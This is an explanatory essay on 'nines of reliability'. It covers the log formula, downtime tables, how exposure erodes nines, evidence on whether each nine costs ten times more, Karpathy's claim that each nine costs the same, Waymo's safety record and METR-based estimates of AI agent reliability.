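# Nines of reliability: how they are counted and what each extra one costs

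## How nines are counted

"Nines" are an informal unit for how close something comes to perfect. A web service that works 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one that works 99.999% of the time has five. Makers of silicon wafers grade the purity of their crystals the same way. In reliability engineering, the unit measures the probability that a system does what it should, on a single try or over a stated period. Counting nines makes it easier to tell apart the figures that interest engineers, which are so close to 100% that they look alike as percentages. It also gives people a simple way to argue about targets. A team can ask for one more nine, and others can object to the expense, since many engineers believe that each nine costs more than the one before.

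Write *p* for reliability, the probability of success. The number of nines is then

*k* = −log10(1 − *p*)

Since 1 − *p* is the probability of failure, each nine cuts that probability by a factor of ten. At 90%, one try in ten fails and *k* is 1; at 99.99%, one in ten thousand fails and *k* is 4. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave these examples in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* when they applied the unit to risks from artificial intelligence. The number of nines is zero for a system that always fails and would be infinite for a perfect one, but no real system is perfect.

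The scale is logarithmic, like the decibel scale for sound, so equal steps in percentage are not equal steps in nines. An exercise in *Nines of Reliability*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, compares two improvements of one percentage point. Going from 62% to 63% adds 0.012 nines, because failures drop only from 38 in a hundred to 37, which few users would notice. Going from 98% to 99% halves failures, from 2 in a hundred to 1, and adds 0.301 nines, about 25 times as much.

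Fractions of a nine are easy to misread. A figure of 99.5% is 2.3 nines, not 2.5, because it only halves the failures of 99%; 2.5 nines is about 99.7%. The data storage industry avoids the problem by rounding down to a whole number. *Durability and Availability of Erasure-Coded Storage Systems with Concurrent Maintenance* (2023) describes a storage system whose mean time to data loss is 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years. Its chance of getting through the first year without losing data is 0.9965, which is 2.5 nines by the formula and two by the industry's count. Rounding down is cautious, but it puts 99.0% and 99.89% in the same class, although a system at 99.0% fails nine times as often.

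### Downtime and failed requests

Software engineers distinguish availability from reliability, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Availability and reliability*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, defines availability as whether a service is running, and reliability as whether it delivers correct results. A cash machine that is always running but sometimes pays out the wrong amount has high availability and poor reliability. Both are probabilities, so engineers can express either in nines.

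For availability the usual yardstick is time. Google's *Availability Table* converts each level into the downtime that it allows, assuming no planned outages:

| Nines | Availability | Downtime per year | Per month | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 36.5 days | 3 days | 2.4 hours |
| 2 | 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours | 14.4 minutes |
| 3 | 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes | 1.44 minutes |
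| 4 | 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes | 8.64 seconds |
| 5 | 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 25.9 seconds | 0.87 seconds |

Availability depends on how often a service breaks and how long each repair takes. In *The Calculus of Service Availability*, Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) write it as the mean time to failure divided by the sum of that time and the mean time to repair. A team can therefore gain a nine by having a tenth as many outages or by repairing each one in a tenth of the time. Three complete outages of 20 minutes each add up to an hour, which is enough to miss a four-nines target for the year even if the service runs perfectly the rest of the time.

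Clock time suits a service that is either up or down. Google's services run in many places at once, and some part of them is nearly always working, so the company counts requests instead. Google's *Embracing Risk* defines availability this way, as the share of requests that succeed over some window, such as a day. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of four nines can return up to 250 errors and still meet it. Counting requests also accounts for changes in traffic. Ten minutes of outage add the same downtime at the busiest hour as at night, but far more requests fail at the busiest hour. The method also works for jobs that have no uptime, such as a nightly program that copies customer records into a database and can succeed or fail on each record. Its weakness is that it treats all requests as equally important, even though a failed sign-up may lose a customer and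 a failed background check for new email will go unnoticed.

### Exposure

A count of nines is meaningless without a unit, such as per request, per mile or per year. *The March of Nines*, an essay on The Technium, the blog of the technology writer Kevin Kelly, gives round figures for human drivers of about one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million. That is six nines per mile for avoiding injury crashes and eight for avoiding fatal ones. Official American data roughly agree. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, a summary from the federal road safety agency, lists 36,297 fatal crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles, or 1.1 per 100 million. It also lists 74 people injured per 100 million miles. One crash can injure several people, so the rate of injury crashes is somewhat lower than one per million miles.

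The same driver has fewer nines over a longer distance. Licensed drivers in the United States averaged 13,735 miles in 2024, according to *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). At one injury crash per million miles, or six nines per mile, a year of driving carries a risk of about 1.4%, which is 1.9 nines. Over sixty years at that pace, the chance of at least one injury crash is about 56%, or a quarter of a nine. For fatal crashes, the driver has 3.9 nines over a year and 2.1 over sixty years. The number of nines also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting all 6.18 million crashes that police reported in 2024, of every kind, gives 5.7 nines per mile.

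The general rule takes a few lines to derive. If each try fails with probability *f*, then *N* independent tries all succeed with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. At least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *Nf* as long as *Nf* is small. Taking logarithms,

−log10(*Nf*) = −log10(*f*) − log10(*N*)

The chance that *N* tries all succeed has about log10(*N*) fewer nines than the chance that one try does. Ten tries lose one nine and a thousand lose three, so a program with four nines on each run has about one nine over 1,000 runs. The exact chance of at least one failure in those 1,000 runs is 9.5%. A yearly figure has 2.6 fewer nines than a daily one, since 2.6 is the logarithm of 365.

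The approximation becomes inaccurate when the number of runs approaches one divided by the failure rate. For the same program over 10,000 runs, it gives zero nines, which would mean certain failure, but the true chance of at least one failure is 63%. The program runs 10,000 times on average up to and including its first failure, and each added nine multiplies that number by ten. *Nines of Reliability* makes the same point about risks of ruin, where one more nine means a tenfold longer expected life.

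The same arithmetic applies to a chain of steps that must all succeed, with steps in place of tries. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still takes, calculates that a task of 100 independent steps succeeds 36.6% of the time at 99% per step (0.99 to the power 100), and 0.6% of the time at 95% per step. The paper then uses the same formula to find how many steps such a system can run before a person checks its work. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and each unchecked stretch must succeed with probability *R*, the longest stretch is log *R* / log *p* steps, rounded down. If *R* is 90%, a system with two nines per step can go 10 steps between checks, and one with three nines can go 105. The calculation assumes that each check catches every error.

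A web service forms a chain with the other services it cannot run without, such as a shared database. Google's engineers have a rule of thumb that each of these critical dependencies should have one more nine than the service that relies on it, which Treynor and colleagues call the "rule of the extra 9". In their worked example, a service with a four-nines target, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, has five critical dependencies at five nines each. Together the dependencies account for 26 of those minutes, leaving 27 for the service's own faults. Ten such dependencies would leave nothing, which matches the loss of one nine given by the logarithm of ten. A dependency that appears in several branches of the system counts only once, because a single failure of it already brings the whole service down.

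### Nines of safety

In 2021 the mathematician Terence Tao proposed using the same unit for risks to people. His "nines of safety" apply the formula above to the probability of avoiding a bad outcome, such as death, illness or an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite him for this measure. Tao objected to percentages because their meaning depends on the setting. Sixty percent of the vote is a landslide, while a 60% chance of surviving an operation is alarming. People tolerate weather forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 nines), but most would refuse to board an aircraft with a 0.1% chance of crashing (three nines).

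The scale is convenient because it turns multiplication into addition. A precaution that fails one time in ten, independently of everything else, adds one nine to the existing safety. Seat belts roughly halve the death rate in car accidents, so they add about 0.3 nines. The exposure rule applies to groups of people as well as periods of time. A disease that kills 2% of those who catch it leaves each patient with 1.7 nines, but if a family of ten all catch it, the chance of at least one death is 18% and the family has only 0.7 nines. Tao wanted people to debate how many nines a safety measure adds, instead of asking, as they tend to, whether it is certain to work.

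He also warned that the exposure rule assumes independent tries. Suppose that nine workers in ten always do a task flawlessly, and that the tenth lacks the training and always fails. Asking a randomly chosen worker to do the task once gives one nine of safety. Asking that same worker a thousand times still gives one nine, because the result is the same every time, although the rule would have predicted almost none. The rule can only err by overstating the loss. The chance of at least one failure can never exceed *Nf*, however the tries are related, so exposure can remove at most log10(*N*) nines.

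Several readers objected that the people the unit is meant to help are the most likely to misread it. Many of them do not know that each step on the Richter scale means ten times more shaking, and they may well mistake the step from two nines to three for a modest gain. One critic preferred to say that a measure makes people "ten times safer", or that lightning kills one person in ten million each year, since neither phrase needs explaining. This seems right for public messages, because a ratio carries the same information and nobody has to convert 0.7 nines back into a percentage. The objection is much weaker for people who combine risks for a living, because they would have to take the logarithms anyway.

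### What the number leaves out

The number of nines does not measure how much harm a system's failures do. Google gives the example of an application that stores people's contacts. One fault stops some profile pictures from loading, and another shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. If each affects one request in ten thousand, both leave the service with four nines. Google's engineers would fix the missing pictures while the service kept running, but they would think it right to take the whole service down until they had found the fault behind the leak, even though this would reduce availability.

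The same problem arises with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by acting in other software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average success rate gives a harmless formatting error the same weight as the deletion of a user's files. They score harm separately, multiplying the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging it in would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. In aviation, the target itself specifies the severity. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American regulator's aim of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per hour for that class of failure alone.

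A count also doesn't show whether failures are scattered or clustered. The 250 errors that a four-nines service may return in a day could be spread across 250 users, most of whom would try again and succeed, or they could all occur in one total outage of about nine seconds. Over a quarter of a year, the same allowance permits 13 minutes of total outage, which for some businesses is far worse than a steady, low rate of errors.

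Failures can also be concentrated in particular tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has one nine, and so does an agent that fails at random one time in ten on every task. The consistency measure that Rabanser and colleagues use averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is now the success rate on each task. It is 1 for the predictable agent and 0.64 for the random one. A user can learn which task not to give the predictable agent, but needs to check every result from the random one.

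Bunched failures matter most for backups. If three copies of some data are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three should be unavailable together only once in a billion tries, which is nine nines. Treynor and colleagues do this calculation but write that in practice three copies fall far short of nine nines, though they achieve well over three, because the copies don't fail independently. A broken network link can cut off several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and even wide geographic separation does not rule this out. Two different systems in nearby buildings may protect the data better than the same system on two continents.

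## The view that each nine costs ten times more

Engineers who run online services often say that each added nine costs about ten times as much as the one before. The blog post *10x/9 Rule* states that every extra nine in a service's target makes the system ten times more reliable and ten times more expensive. Its author had heard the rule from other people and doubted it at first, but decided that it matched experience. *Service Reliability Mathematics*, a practitioner's guide, says that each nine takes an order of magnitude more engineering effort and operational complexity. In Datadog's recorded talk *Solving reliability fears with service level objectives (Google)* (2018), two Google engineers said that costs grow "exponentially" as reliability approaches 100%, which could mean a factor of ten per nine or a factor of two.

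Taken literally, the rule is severe. A service that costs $1 million at two nines would cost $1 billion at five.

### Evidence for the factor of ten

The rule has no clear origin, and none of these sources gives cost data for it. *10x/9 Rule* acknowledges that cost is harder to calculate than downtime and depends on the product, the technology and the staff. Google's book on running reliable services gives a higher figure, saying that an improvement "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". But the book does not say that an increment is a nine, and it offers no data, so the remark is not evidence for a factor of 100 per nine. The closest thing to a price in the same chapter is a comparison of clusters in Bigtable, Google's large storage system. Clusters with plenty of spare capacity cost perhaps two to ten times as much as those with little. But the extra money buys faster responses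 as well as reliability, and Google does not say how many nines separate the two.

The closest thing to a measured series comes from military hardware. Forbes, Long and colleagues (2008), in *Developing A Reliability Investment Model*, compared spending with results in 17 American programs, mostly for aircraft and their parts. They divided each program's spending by the price of one unit, so that they could compare a jet with a pump, and fitted the formula

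investment / unit price = (*r* / 0.366)^2.12

where *r* is the gain in mean time between failures, divided by the starting value. One more nine makes that time ten times longer, so *r* is 9 and the work costs about 890 times the unit price. For two nines *r* is 99, and the cost is about 160 times higher again.

That looks much worse than the tenfold rule, but the formula depends on the size of the gain, not on the starting point. A team that gained one nine and later began a second program to gain another would pay 890 times the unit price each time, as long as the unit price stayed the same. Two nines would then cost twice as much as one, which matches the claim by Andrej Karpathy, formerly head of AI at Tesla, that each nine costs the same. The data can't show which reading is right, because each program supplies only one gain. Only one of the 17 programs, for a fighter radar that ended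 up running about 20 times longer between failures, gained more than a nine.

The fit is also loose for the largest gains. The radar's improvement cost about 750 times its unit price, while a battlefield command system's smaller gain, nearly eightfold, cost about 2,260 times its unit price. The exponent also depends on which variable is predicted. Forbes and colleagues predicted gains from spending and then inverted the result. Predicting spending from gains with the same 17 points gives an exponent of about 1.7, and the ratio between two nines and one falls from 160 to about 64.

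Estimates for software are far lower. *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems* (Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick, 2001) discusses IEC 61508, an international safety standard whose four "safety integrity levels" are one nine apart. A level 1 protection system may fail between one time in 10 and one in 100 when something triggers it. At level 4 the range is one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. For costs, the paper uses COCOMO II, a model of programming effort based on data from past projects. The model's multiplier for required reliability runs from 0.82, where a failure would be a slight inconvenience, to 1.26, where it would endanger life, so going from the lowest to the highest adds only 54% to the effort.

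*The Cost of Quality* (Ganssle, 2012) reports a somewhat higher figure from another paper by Benediktsson, in which level 3 software takes about 1.7 times the effort of ordinary software. Good development processes could save enough to offset even that increase. However, these multipliers come from COCOMO II, a model that grades software by how bad a failure would be. It doesn't include how often the finished programs failed, so it can't be used to calculate the cost of each extra nine.

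The increase in cost is also small for data center buildings. *A Simple Model for Determining True Total Cost of Ownership*, by Koomey, Brill and colleagues, uses construction costs from a review of sixteen large computer sites. Power and cooling equipment cost $23,800 per kilowatt in the second-highest reliability class and $26,000 in the highest, or 9% more. The paper does not define those classes in nines, and building failures are only one cause of service outages.

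The factor of ten is therefore a guess by experienced people, and the available data do not support any single factor. Companies have long had trouble with this question. *The ROI of software dependability* (Boehm, Huang and colleagues, 2004) says that dependability had a weak business case in most organizations because they lacked good models of the return on such spending.

### Why later nines should cost more

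There are still good reasons to expect the cost to rise. One is that a team that wants the fourth nine has to respond quickly. In the example from Treynor and colleagues, a four-nines service has only 27 minutes a year for its own faults. They expect one complete outage and three partial ones, each affecting a fifth of the service. Together these are equivalent to 1.6 complete outages, which leaves 17 minutes to detect and end each one. Monitoring takes two minutes to raise the alarm and the engineer on call takes five to start work, so ten minutes remain for the repair.

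At five nines the same division leaves 1.7 minutes per outage, which is less time than the alarm takes, so extra staff would not help. The team has to build software that detects a fault and switches to a backup automatically, which is a different and larger job than being on call. The team must also keep paying people to watch the automation. According to *10x/9 Rule*, engineers in Sweden earn 40% more while on call, whether or not anything breaks.

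Adding a nine to one service also raises costs for the teams that run its dependencies. Under Google's rule of the extra nine, a service that moves from three nines to four needs its critical dependencies to move from four to five. Treynor and colleagues say a service usually has five to ten such dependencies. The service's owners can avoid some of that expense by making a dependency less critical, for instance by keeping a copy of recent data to use while a database is down, though someone has to design and test that fallback.

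Google's engineers also count the features that a team does not build because its members are working on reliability, a cost that is harder to see in a budget. Changes are a common cause of failures, so a team that wants more nines also has to release them more slowly. An engineer with long experience at large cloud providers described this in a comment on *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post by the artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety researcher Steven Byrnes. The engineer wrote that after about three nines, costs rise even faster than reliability, and that teams must refuse features that are too complicated to prove correct, specify every change in more detail and investigate harmless oddities.

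All of this makes it likely that each nine costs more than the last, but doesn't show that it costs ten times more. The increase also varies from one nine to the next. A team that has automated its recovery to reach the fifth nine may find that the same software handles many other faults at little extra cost. Treynor and colleagues themselves say that several Google services have consistently done better than four nines through thorough use of known practices, without "superhuman effort".

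### What backups buy

Backups are the clearest exception to the tenfold rule, at least at first. If each copy of a system fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, each one adds two nines for about the same money, so the cost per nine stays flat.

The calculation changes once the copies can fail together. Let *f* be the failure rate of one copy and *b* the share of its failures that hit every copy at once. With *n* copies, the chance that all of them are down is approximately

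*bf* + ((1 − *b*)*f*)^*n*

If *f* is 1% and *b* is a tenth, common-cause failures alone take down every copy 0.1% of the time. A pair of copies then has 2.97 nines instead of four, and a third copy raises that to 3.00. The first term does not contain *n*, so adding more copies cannot raise reliability above three nines. Halving the share of common-cause failures would add 0.3 nines, but engineers would have to find and separate what the copies have in common, such as a power supply, a network link or a faulty update, which is slow work with no fixed price.

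Software is a hard case because identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. One remedy is to have separate teams write programs for the same job and put the programs' outputs to a vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simulated missile-defense problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable individually, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Independence would have produced far fewer shared failures, so they rejected the assumption with high statistical confidence. Separate teams had trouble with the same difficult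 inputs. A vote among several versions can still be more reliable than a single program, but multiplying their failure rates exaggerates the benefit.

### Proving a nine

In one respect the tenfold rule is exactly right. A system that fails with probability *f* on each independent try gets through *n* of them with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, as in the exposure rule. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester needs enough tries that a system with that rate would pass only 5% of the time:

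(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3 / *f*

The last step works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*. Statisticians call the result, 3/*f*, the rule of three. Showing three nines takes about 3,000 tries without a failure, showing four takes about 30,000, and each further nine takes ten times as many. A single failure raises the number of tries needed from 3/*f* to about 4.7/*f*. If a change to the system makes earlier tries irrelevant, the count starts again.

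The tenfold increase applies to the cost of proving reliability, whatever it costs to build the system. Forbes and colleagues separate these two costs in their model of a reliability program. They point out that even if a design has already reached its goal, the program must still test it long enough to show that with a stated confidence. They left the cost of this testing for later work, so their investment formula does not show how quickly that cost grows.

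The rule of three matters more when trials take longer. The Google service with 2.5 million requests a day handles 30,000 of them in about 17 minutes, which would be enough to test for a fourth nine if requests failed independently. In practice, 17 minutes without a failure would prove little, because requests made close together tend to succeed or fail together. The strictest level of IEC 61508 permits a continuously running system at most one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. Proving that by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years with a thousand copies running side by side. As Benediktsson and colleagues describe, the standard relies heavily on how engineers do the work, and at that level it strongly recommends mathematical proofs and formal specifications alongside statistical testing.

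### Stopping at the nine that pays

People who believe in the tenfold rule usually conclude that a team should choose its target by comparing costs with benefits. Google's example is a service with $1 million in revenue and requests of equal value. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% means that another 0.09% of requests succeed, which adds $900 in revenue. If the fourth nine costs more than that, it is not worth adding.

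The fifth nine would be worth $90 and the sixth $9. Because each nine is worth a tenth as much as the one before, the advice to stop at some point would hold even if every nine cost the same, though people justify it with the tenfold rule. Under that rule, the return on each dollar falls a hundredfold per nine, so the stopping point comes sooner.

Users also stop noticing extra reliability once failures are much rarer than faults in their internet connection. Google measured typical error rates for internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower target than its business products because new features mattered more. *10x/9 Rule* describes the opposite choice at a video streaming company, where the chief technology officer wanted five nines from a product with severe reliability problems.

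Google enforces its targets with an error budget, which is the amount of failure that the target permits. A 99.9% target permits about 43 minutes of complete outage a month. In one example from Datadog's recording, a faulty release does as much damage as a 30-minute outage, leaving 13 minutes for the rest of the period. Developers may keep releasing changes until the budget runs out, after which they may release only urgent security fixes and repairs to whatever caused the trouble. The budget gives developers a reason to ask for more testing themselves when it runs low, and it discourages reliability engineers from blocking releases when plenty is left.

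This reasoning depends on failures being small, numerous and recoverable. Treynor and colleagues exempt antilock brakes and pacemakers from their advice against chasing the last fraction of a percent. If a single failure would destroy $1 billion, the same step from three nines to four is worth $900,000 each time that failure could happen. A permanent loss also includes everything that would have come afterwards, so it may have no obvious upper limit. An error budget doesn't help in that case, because the first failure uses up the whole budget and there is no later period in which it resets.

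Byrnes describes a sensor that his colleagues at a former engineering job built for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They could test it for heat, vacuum and radiation separately, but they could not rehearse the flight. They had to define the conditions it would meet and build models that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. Engineers in this position design tests to produce detailed measurements, because a mismatch with the models can reveal a mistake even when the sensor passes. The sensor worked on its first real attempt. By the formula above, one success shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%, so nearly all the reason to trust it had to come from the models and the earlier tests.

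## Karpathy's march of nines: each nine costs the same

In the October 2025 podcast *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving cars had taken so long. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in a Waymo self-driving car in about 2014. He thought the product was close, but it took many more years. He explained that a demo that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work". In five years at Tesla, his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", with more still to go.

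That is one nine every 20 to 30 months. The estimate comes from memory, and Karpathy said he wasn't sure of the count. He also didn't say whether he meant nines per mile or per drive, which affects how many nines remain but not the pace.

People were already using the phrase about Tesla by 2020, before the interview. Many retellings have Karpathy saying that each nine is harder than the last, which contradicts what he said and is close to the tenfold rule. If the first nine costs 1, five nines cost 5 under Karpathy's rule and 11,111 under the tenfold rule (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000). A team with three nines has therefore covered 60% of the cost of five under Karpathy's rule, but only 1% under the tenfold rule.

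### Patel's objections

People often blame the slow progress of self-driving on the high cost of a crash, Patel said, which suggests that coding agents could go into use with fewer nines. Karpathy thought this was true only of casual programming. A mistake in production software can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". Patel then added a point in Karpathy's favor. He put human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and noted that an agent writing code all day would get through the same amount of work much sooner. (At the average American mileage, 400,000 miles would take 29 years, which strengthens the point about exposure.)

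Another objection was that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which current AI models already have. Putting such a model into a new line of work might then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of that work new teams could skip. He said language models still make many mistakes and have gaps that someone has to fill.

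He conceded more on economics, since another copy of a program costs far less than another car, and he agreed that software is "a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But he expected law, insurance and public opinion to slow agents as they had slowed self-driving cars, and he asked what the equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo would be.

### When each nine could take the same work

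Karpathy described the work as patching one pocket of bad behavior after another. A simple model shows how each nine could take the same amount of work. Suppose that all of a car's failures come from separate kinds of edge case, such as a mattress in the road or a police officer directing traffic by hand. A hundred kinds each cause a failure on one drive in 1,000, another hundred each on one in 10,000, another hundred each on one in 100,000, and so on. The first group causes failures on 10% of drives, the second on 1% and the third on 0.1%. Together, all the groups cause failures on about 11.1% of drives. Repairing the first group reduces that to 1.11%, and repairing the second reduces it to 0.111%. Each nine takes 100 repairs, so every nine takes the same amount of work if every repair does.

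But the cases become harder to find with each nine. A given case in the first group turns up about once in 1,000 drives, and one in the second group about once in 10,000. Engineers must therefore search ten times as much data for each nine, just as they must run ten times as many tests under the rule of three. A company whose customers already drive millions of miles with cameras running can collect that data cheaply. If a company has to pay test drivers, the search will soon cost more than the repairs, and the company's total costs will come close to following the tenfold rule.

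The model also assumes that every group contains the same number of kinds. If each group instead contains about three times as many kinds as the one before (√10 ≈ 3.16), and each kind is still ten times rarer, then each group causes about a third as many failures as the one before, instead of a tenth, so a nine takes two groups. The first nine needs 100 + 316 = 416 repairs and the second needs 1,000 + 3,162 = 4,162, so the tenfold rule now applies to the number of repairs. If each group contains ten times as many kinds as the one before, every group causes the same number of failures, and repairing the common kinds barely helps.

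Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). If enough of the danger comes from a huge number of very rare surprises, a team can't reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing each failure, because it will almost never meet the same surprise twice. The car has to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them. In the model, common sense lets one repair cover many kinds of surprise at once. A car that can interpret a raised hand doesn't need separate fixes for police officers, road workers and children. Karpathy's rule is therefore plausible for a system that generalizes well and has easily collected data, but much less plausible for one that has to learn each case separately.

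### Waymo's record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

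Waymo has now driven about that far. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) covers the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a gain of about three quarters of a nine. At one injury crash per million miles, the round figure used earlier, human drivers would have had about 270 crashes and Waymo's cars about 49, a gap too large to be luck.

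The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths. Human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison. To show that it is one nine better than human drivers on fatalities, Waymo would need to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death.

New places also bring new edge cases. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said nobody was hurt, so the incident would not appear in a count of injury crashes. City service continued at more than half a million rides a week, so Karpathy's 2025 remark that Waymo had "very few cars" is out of date.

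None of this can settle what a nine costs, because that would take figures for spending and failures at several dates, with the same definition of failure and on the same kinds of road. Waymo's result compares its cars with human drivers over one period, and its spending also pays for vehicles, new cities and the remote staff who help the cars. Karpathy said he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's system, but he suspected that those staff do more than passengers realize, which would mean that some of the service's reliability comes from people.

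### AI agents from one run to the next

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether AI agents have become more reliable as they have become more capable. They gave two sets of tasks to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first set, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. The second was 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent tried every task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where possible. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data. They scored the results on twelve measures.

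Over those 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Recent models broke fewer rules and estimated their own chances of success more accurately.

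So consistency had not improved as much as capability. But the scores can't be converted into nines, because they average several qualities and leave out the raw success rate. The tests were also too small to show many nines. By the rule of three, even an agent that passed all 825 GAIA runs would have shown at most 2.4 nines, and one that passed all 130 τ-bench runs only 1.6.

### How long a nine takes

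A better test of Karpathy's rule comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rates each task, mostly in software, by how long a human expert needs for it. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. *tdko's Shortform*, by the forum user tdo (2025), gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra (2026), puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours at 50% (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could no longer give reliable figures above 16 hours.

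It publishes no figure for 99% success, which would require many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. This is the chain rule from earlier with minutes in place of steps. If *T* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, it fails on a task of length *t* with probability

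*f* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*T*) ≈ 0.69 *t*/*T*

where the approximation holds for tasks much shorter than *T*. The number of nines is then about log10(*T*/*t*) + 0.16. For 99% success, *t* has to be about one seventieth of *T*. An agent with a *T* of 12 hours would have two nines on tasks of about 10 minutes.

To gain another nine on the same task, the agent needs a *T* ten times as long, which takes 3.3 doublings, since 2^3.3 is about 10. When Ord wrote in May 2025, METR had found that *T* doubled every seven months, so a nine took almost two years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which shortens the wait for a nine to 13 months. If the doubling time stays constant, each nine takes as long as the one before, as Karpathy said. The two-year figure is within the range of his pace at Tesla, though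 that may be a coincidence.

Each nine can take the same amount of time but cost more than the last. In the interview, Patel described a construction boom that would multiply the world's AI computing power by ten in a year or two. If spending also grows tenfold in the time it takes to gain a nine, each nine costs ten times as much as the one before.

### Newer data on task length

If an agent's failure rate is constant, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 32% of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For GPT-5 it was only 18%. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data persuaded him that agents are most likely to fail early in a task. The new curve replaces *t*/*T* with a power of it, (*t*/*T*)^*k*, where *k* is about 0.6 for AI agents and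 0.37 for people.

With *k* at 0.6, a tenfold cut in failures requires *T* to grow by 10^(1/0.6), or about 46 times. That takes 5.5 doublings, or 39 months at the older pace and 22 at the newer one. Each nine still takes as long as the last, but longer than it would with *k* at 1. The tasks an agent completes 99% of the time would be less than a thousandth as long as those it completes half the time, so an agent with a *T* of 12 hours would have two nines only on tasks of about 37 seconds or less. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% length about 20 times longer. Ord called lengths at that level "deeply uncertain".

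The early failures may depend more on which tasks were chosen than on chance or worsening performance during a task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures occurred at random each minute, nearly all of those tasks would have had mixed results.

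*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Estimates of the time per nine are therefore more trustworthy than estimates of how many nines an agent has today. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a fixed number of doublings doesn't always represent the same amount of progress.

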